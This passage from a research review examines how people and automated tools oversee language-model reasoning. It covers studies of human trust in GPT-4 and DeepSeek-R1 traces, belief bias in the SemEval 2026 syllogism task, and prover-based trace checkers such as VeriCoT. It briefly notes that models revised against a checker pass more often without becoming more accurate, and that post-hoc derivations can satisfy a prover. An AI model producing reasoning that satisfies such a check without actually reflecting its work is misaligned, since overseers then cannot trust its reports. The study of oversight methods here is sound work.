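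The group with guidance got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, which is not a significant difference. Always deferring to GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. The guidance was mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

These null results come from tests of two simple protocols, using two-option questions and people without the relevant expertise. The main experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four right answers in 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Recchia and colleagues did not test stronger methods such as debates over several turns, and they say one can conclude little from their results about scalable oversight in general.

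Their more striking result is that research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Deferring to a model that is usually right is sensible, and one participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." But a good reason to start out confident is not a reason to become more so. If E is the evidence that someone finds, their confidence should change like this:

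log odds after = log odds before + log[P(E | answer right) / P(E | answer wrong)]

If someone judges these probabilities correctly, the last term averages zero or less over the evidence found when an answer is wrong, so their average confidence in wrong answers should stay level or fall. Average confidence rose, so people must have misjudged what they found. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which is weak support when a search is unlikely to find a contradiction.

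Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the evidence that was easiest to find on those 12 questions may have been misleading, which would also help explain why GPT-4 got them wrong. A group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate these explanations, but both groups in the study saw it.

### Skipping the check or missing the error

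According to the selective scrutiny account, readers accept an agreeable conclusion without checking the reasoning, but they may instead check it and miss what is wrong. Park and colleagues' results suggest that many readers do the latter. With a matching verdict, 55% of people reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, compared with 4% when it was clean, so about half must have read closely enough to notice the contradiction.

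Only 31% reported an error when a step was missing. The researchers assigned people to the problems at random, so roughly a quarter of readers would presumably have noticed a contradiction but did not report a missing step. Not reading can't explain this. They may have supplied the step themselves, as a reader might with the roses argument, or thought the step too obvious for its absence to count as an error.

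Selective scrutiny also predicts that people will be better at telling flawed reasoning from error-free reasoning when they dislike the verdict, because that is when they check. The d′ estimates show no such advantage. But participants knew they would be asked about errors, so they had a reason to check reasoning whose verdict they liked too. Readers who are not looking for errors may check less often.

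The freelancers also did the check, at least if they followed their instructions. They spent 20 minutes researching each question and still became more confident in wrong answers. Nobody knows how many would have done any research if it had been optional.

In many studies, the effect of agreeing with a conclusion is hard to separate from the effect of ability. A reader who knows the subject is more likely both to reject a wrong answer and to find the error behind it, so a correlation between the two may reflect knowledge alone, not an effect of agreement on attention. The same problem affects the reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues' data, where people who hardly consulted the model may have done well because they already knew the answer. General reasoning skill seems to matter less. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, scores on a syllogism test were only weakly correlated with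 accuracy on the main task (r = .15).

Researchers can separate agreement from ability by assigning the conclusion at random, as Park and colleagues did, or by recording people's opinions before they see the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did. They also need to plant errors independently of the conclusion and include some reasoning without errors, because calculating sensitivity requires a false alarm rate. They need to record how long people spend on each step, as Stupple and Ball did for the premises of syllogisms, to find out whether people skipped the check. None of these studies of people reading model output does all of this.

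### Formats people like and formats that help

Readers' preferences are an unreliable guide to which way of presenting a solution works best. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in every format. They then planted errors in some of the solutions. In the table, "located the error" means that people picked the exact step, and "false alarms" are errors reported in correct solutions.

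| | Preferred by | Located the error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

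The most popular format, preferred by 13 of 50 people (26%), was one of the worst for locating errors. But plain reasoning had 11 votes, so the difference in preference means little. The two formats that tied for second place were the two best for locating errors. Participants had some awareness of this, since they most often chose plain reasoning (16 people) when Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect.

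The difference in locating errors is more convincing than the difference in false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with 21 of 22 errors located with plain reasoning and 12 of 21 with a plan. The false alarms would number only 2 in 26 correct solutions with plain reasoning and 5 in 26 with a plan. The study does not test belief bias directly, because the researchers did not vary whether people found the conclusion believable.

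Ratings of traces can be misleading too. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate traces or explanations of four kinds, and DeepSeek-R1's original traces came last for interpretability. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, went further by testing whether such traces help people judge answers. They showed 125 people DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard maths and science problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, in one of five conditions:

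| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Original trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' results, adding the trace to the answer raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.16 with the answer alone to 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with two-sided arguments. These results are more favorable to traces than their summary suggests. They call traces "persuasive but not informative" and say that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments by 25 people, so there is no good evidence that either traces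 or two-sided arguments work better. People did accept the fewest wrong answers with two-sided arguments, which matters more when accepting an error would do serious harm.

Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated DeepSeek-R1's actual trace helpful 56.5% of the time and the one-sided argument 83.0% of the time, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument afterwards. People evidently judged how satisfying the explanation was, since they could not have learned from DeepSeek-V3's argument how DeepSeek-R1 had worked.

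### Which steps mattered to the model

A reader who checks every step may still misunderstand how the model used those steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on primary-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. They counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. They turned off random sampling, so chance could not have caused the change.

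Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions with four options, one of which was correct. They averaged 29.0%, where guessing would score 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half chose the same option, that option was right only 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that plausible options drew people away from the right one.

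One question shows why. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model wrote something else. The natural choice is a sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model didn't need it, presumably because the original problem still contained the number.

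The test therefore measures influence on what the model writes next, not logical support. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either may change nothing, even though the model needs the fact. The low scores show that a reader cannot easily reconstruct how a trace came about, not that people are bad at checking arguments. Even if a derivation about whales is sound, it would be risky to infer that the model relied on the premise about mammals.

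### Readers who know the answer

Traces help most when readers can check them. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to visualise reasoning, people who read plain traces judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases. The problems were easy to verify, so visualisation had little room to improve on this. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users described long traces as repetitive and hard to follow, and some said they checked steps against their own knowledge or searched online. Sixteen other people then tried a tool that flags suspect steps and shows what depends on them, and said in interviews that it helped them find errors.

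Prior knowledge can make a trace unnecessary. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem before showing them the AI's answer. Those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly without any explanation and 63.6% with the trace. Those who said they did not know how to solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without any explanation and 58.9% with the trace. The first group was probably small, and people chose their own category, so the apparent harm to knowledgeable readers may be due to chance. Still, a trace plausibly offers less to someone who can already check the answer.

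Experts may also be better at resisting wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, tutors followed incorrect AI suggestions less often than people recruited online did. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, but highlighting the relevant passages did not.

An expert who knows the answer, like a monitor with a certified answer, has good reason to reject a solution that contradicts it. If the expert needs only the answer, they can also reasonably spend less time checking a solution that agrees with it. But spending less time is a mistake if the expert has to vouch for the reasoning, for instance because a developer will train other models on it.

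The source of the expert's confidence also matters. A surgeon who has worked out the answer to a medical question has evidence independent of the model. The freelancers were confident largely because they had been told that the model was usually right, so their agreement with its answer added little evidence beyond the model's record.

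## Checks that test the argument apart from its conclusion

A theorem prover is a program that uses formal rules to determine whether a conclusion follows from premises. Unlike a person or a language model, it has no prior knowledge of whales, so its result for the whale argument depends only on the argument's form. But a prover accepts only formulas, so someone has to translate the argument first.

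### A competition on content effects

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, set this problem as Task 11 of its 2026 round. Entrants built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how plausible they were. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow. Two subtasks were in English and two covered 12 languages. One subtask in each pair added irrelevant premises that systems had to ignore.

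For the subtasks without irrelevant premises, the ranking used this score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The "content effect" here averages the absolute sizes of two kinds of accuracy gap. The first is between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, which can reflect belief. The second is between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which reflects a general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid".

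A content bias score that also reflects the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments can make a system look biased by content when it is not. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* reports a version in which a language model translated each argument and a solver alone decided whether it was valid. This version got 50.5% of valid arguments right when they were believable and 53.9% when they were not, compared with 98.0% and 97.2% for invalid arguments. Believability made almost no difference, but the official content effect was 26.28 because the system rejected about half of the valid arguments.

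Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, object that the score is also unstable on small samples. The English test had 191 syllogisms, about 48 of each of the four kinds. One wrong answer lowers accuracy for its kind by about 2.1 points. That affects two of the four gaps, so the content effect becomes about 1.05 and the score falls from 100 to about 58, even though a single error cannot show that content influenced anything. In the leaderboard reproduced in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), a system with one error scored 57.68 and a system with four errors scored 95.81. The four errors must have fallen evenly across the four kinds, leaving almost no gaps.

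Kartáč and colleagues also calculate the content effect to expect from a system that ignores content and has the same accuracy a on every kind of problem. With N problems of each kind, it is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

This is above zero because accuracy varies by chance and the positive and negative gaps don't cancel out. For a system with 98% accuracy on this test, the expected value is 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. Only four submissions to the English subtask had a content effect significantly different from that of such a system. So the ranking below the perfect scores is a poor guide to which methods reduce belief bias, although a test this small could also miss a modest bias.

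### Replacing the content or translating it

At least nine teams got all the English syllogisms right. Muhamad and colleagues did so by removing the content. Google's Gemini 3 Flash replaced the terms in each argument with the letters A, B and C, and rewrote it using only sentences of the form "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". A program then found the term the premises share, worked out the argument's form, and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. The roses argument becomes "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all C are A", which is not in the table. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score with a similar lookup.

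Gemini had little bias to remove, since it judged 98.4% of the English arguments correctly without rewriting. One of its supposed errors was defensible. It accepted the argument that no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, and therefore some vehicles are bikes. Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to plausibility. But the competition assumed that the things its syllogisms mention exist, and if bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The lookup rejected the argument because it lacks the structure of a syllogism. A perfect score therefore means agreeing with every label, even where the label is logically questionable.

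Kartáč and colleagues translated the arguments into logic instead. Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, turned each sentence into a formula in a separate call, so that it never had to consider the argument as a whole. Simple rules converted the formulas to the right syntax, and a theorem prover called Prover9 decided whether the conclusion followed. The researchers compared this with two alternatives on 500 training problems:

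| | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Model translates, prover judges | 95.8% | 2.3 |

Translation helped only when a prover made the judgment. The formulas still contain names such as "computer", so a model that reads them can still be influenced by what it knows about computers. Translating the sentences separately seems to have been unnecessary, because translating the whole argument in one call worked just as well. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) also found that formal notation alone does not remove the bias. Its small models trained only on formulas got 61% right with a content effect of 31, compared with 90% and 10 for those trained on English.

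On the official English test, the system with Prover9 got 95.3% right and came 19th of 35. This result doesn't show that letters work better than logic, because Gemini is a much stronger model than Qwen3 4B. When Muhamad and colleagues tried both notations with Gemini, the difference was about four arguments in 190. Logic is also more flexible, since a table of 24 forms can't be used for an argument with five premises.

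A system can also reach a perfect score without a translation or a prover. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small classifiers on syllogisms that a program generated from all 256 possible forms, some with nonsense terms. They got perfect scores on three of the four subtasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real terms with placeholders in the training data for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 96.3% right. Such training may produce a model that judges syllogisms well, but an overseer gets only its verdict. A translation produces formulas that someone can inspect, and it needs no access to a model's activations, unlike the interventions in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*.

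### Checking a trace step by step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply translation to whole reasoning traces. Their method, VeriCoT, keeps a growing set of established statements and treats each step of the trace as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it cannot do so after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. A solver checks whether the step conflicts with the established statements. If so, it is a "contradiction".
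3. If the step follows from the established statements, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, the documents or common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with the established statements. If the step still does not follow, it is "ungrounded".

A second model can then judge whether each added premise is acceptable. In one example, the question states that Charlie was born in 2005, and the trace infers that he is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. (Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would contradict this premise. It would actually be ungrounded, since someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15.)

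They tested VeriCoT on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from their published totals:

| | Traces that passed | Right answers when the trace passed | Right answers when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a right answer, which is fair for the logic puzzles, but on biomedical questions a pass made little difference to how likely the answer was to be right. The results also cover only whether answers were right, so they do not show how often VeriCoT judges the reasoning correctly. Without the search for supporting premises, at most 3.3% of traces passed, so nearly every pass depended on premises that a model had supplied.

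The researchers also showed the model the problems VeriCoT flagged and let it revise its traces. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45% to 60%, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. An overseer who uses such a check as feedback may therefore get traces that pass more often but are no more reliable.

### Insects, roses and whales

Feng and colleagues did not test VeriCoT on classic belief-bias problems, but its rules largely determine what would happen. Take the argument that all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, and therefore mice are insects. In logic, the premises are

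∀x (Insect(x) → NeedsOxygen(x)) and ∀x (Mouse(x) → NeedsOxygen(x))

and the conclusion is ∀x (Mouse(x) → Insect(x)). The premises neither establish the conclusion nor rule it out, so VeriCoT would look for support. "Everything that needs oxygen is an insect" would fill the gap. The solver would not object, because this conflicts with neither premise, but a model that judged the added premise should reject it as false.

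The roses argument has the same form, but here the model could offer "all roses are flowers" as common sense. The judge would accept this premise because it is true, and the trace would pass. VeriCoT's verdicts would then show belief bias, since the roses trace would pass and the mice trace would fail. But an overseer could see the problem in VeriCoT's list of premises, because "all roses are flowers" is not in the prompt. When the task is to reason only from the stated premises, an overseer should reject any trace that needs a common-sense premise, even if that premise is true.

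A correct derivation that whales walk needs only the two given premises. If a trace states both premises and then states that whales do not walk, the solver should report a contradiction. (The contradiction also requires the premise that whales exist, because otherwise "all whales walk" and "no whales walk" can both be true.) If the trace skips the given premises and states that whales do not walk, the model may add "whales have no legs" as common sense, and that belief then appears on the list of premises. Restricting the first premise to land mammals would also require an added premise.

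VeriCoT may have trouble checking a trace with the claim that the premises leave open whether whales walk, because that claim is about what follows from the premises rather than about whales. The overseer can give the prover the original premises and conclusion instead. The prover will show that the conclusion follows, so the trace must be wrong.

### What a pass leaves open

The model that translates an argument may have the same beliefs as the model that wrote it. In the argument about cows and birds, a translator could turn "some mammals are not birds" into "no mammals are birds" and make an invalid argument valid. Muhamad and colleagues' own illustration has a fault of this kind. It starts with "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice" and ends with three true statements: felines are animals, cats are animals and cats are felines. The error may be in the paper rather than in Gemini's output,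 but the lookup table could not have caught it either way.

There is little evidence so far that belief causes such errors. *FregeLogic* used its solver to settle close votes among five model-and-prompt combinations. The solver replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one 11 times, always by rejecting a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. But when *FregeLogic* ran the solver on every argument, the solver was slightly more accurate on unbelievable valid arguments than on believable ones, so the eight-of-11 split may be a coincidence.

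A mistranslation usually breaks a valid argument but rarely makes an invalid one valid. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, *FregeLogic*'s solver would be right about 96% of the time when it returns "valid" but only 67% of the time when it returns "invalid". When the result is "invalid", an overseer should therefore check the translation before blaming the reasoning. Even a perfect translation may not prevent a rejection. One of the 11 rejected arguments concludes that some trees are not roses, and the solver would have rejected it however well it was translated, because *FregeLogic*'s formulas never state that trees exist.

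Inconsistent names cause errors too. Qwen3 4B once translated "not composed of computers" as "noncomputer", which Prover9 treated as unrelated to "computer". *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that translates premises, steps and conclusion in a single pass to keep the names consistent.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without relying on a model's judgment. A hand-built grammar of English derives the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings, depending on whether they all read the same book, and FOL-Proof accepts either. It should reject "no mammals are birds" as a translation of "some mammals are not birds". If it cannot complete the search, it abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations for reasoning problems, every answer that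 got through was correct, but this result excludes problems where it abstained.

Most real reasoning is not deductive. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a blood test has good evidence, but the conclusion could still be false. For the step to follow deductively, VeriCoT would need a premise such as "everyone with these results has an infection", which is untrue. It must reject a reasonable inference or accept a false premise. This may be one reason so few of the biomedical and legal traces passed.

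A pass also does not show that the trace produced the answer, since a post-hoc derivation can satisfy a prover too.

### Checks an overseer can afford

An overseer can use the same ideas without a prover:

| Check | Applied to the whale problem | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each premise in the trace with the prompt | Mark "land mammals" as an addition | Automated versions such as VeriCoT, but not on classic belief-bias problems |
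| Repeat the problem with changed content | Replace whales with blargs and compare the verdicts | The effect on models' answers, but not its use for checking traces |
| Judge the argument before seeing the answer | Hide the model's verdict until the reader has written one down | Model monitors on physics solutions, and related experiments on people |

Comparing the premises in the trace with those in the prompt is probably the best place to start, because it requires no other material. It catches facts brought in from outside the prompt, but not a bad inference from the right premises.

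Changing an argument's content while keeping its form can expose a bad inference. If a model calls the whale argument invalid and the same argument about blargs valid, one verdict must be wrong. Running each version several times helps rule out chance. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five models on 81 problems in which other researchers had swapped key nouns for implausible ones. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell by 11 to 41 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell significantly for only two of the five.

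When the models only translated the problems and Prover9 decided the answers, accuracy changed by less than five points. But with every model, this method got fewer problems right than step-by-step reasoning did, even on the altered ones. A method can give the same wrong verdict on both versions of a problem, so agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than disagreement.

The replacement must also preserve the argument's form. Muhamad and colleagues describe a valid argument about dogs, canines and poodles whose French version used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine". This reduced the three terms to two, and their program rejected the argument. If an argument treats "whales" and "cetaceans" as the same thing, replacing them with different nonsense words can instead add a term.

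If the overseer judges the argument before seeing the model's answer, the answer can't influence the verdict. The overseer's own beliefs still can, because the argument still ends with a conclusion about walking whales. Lambell, Evans and Handley found that directing people's attention to the premises did not reduce the influence of belief. An overseer could instead judge the version about blargs first and then read the one about whales. No published study seems to have tried this with reasoning traces.
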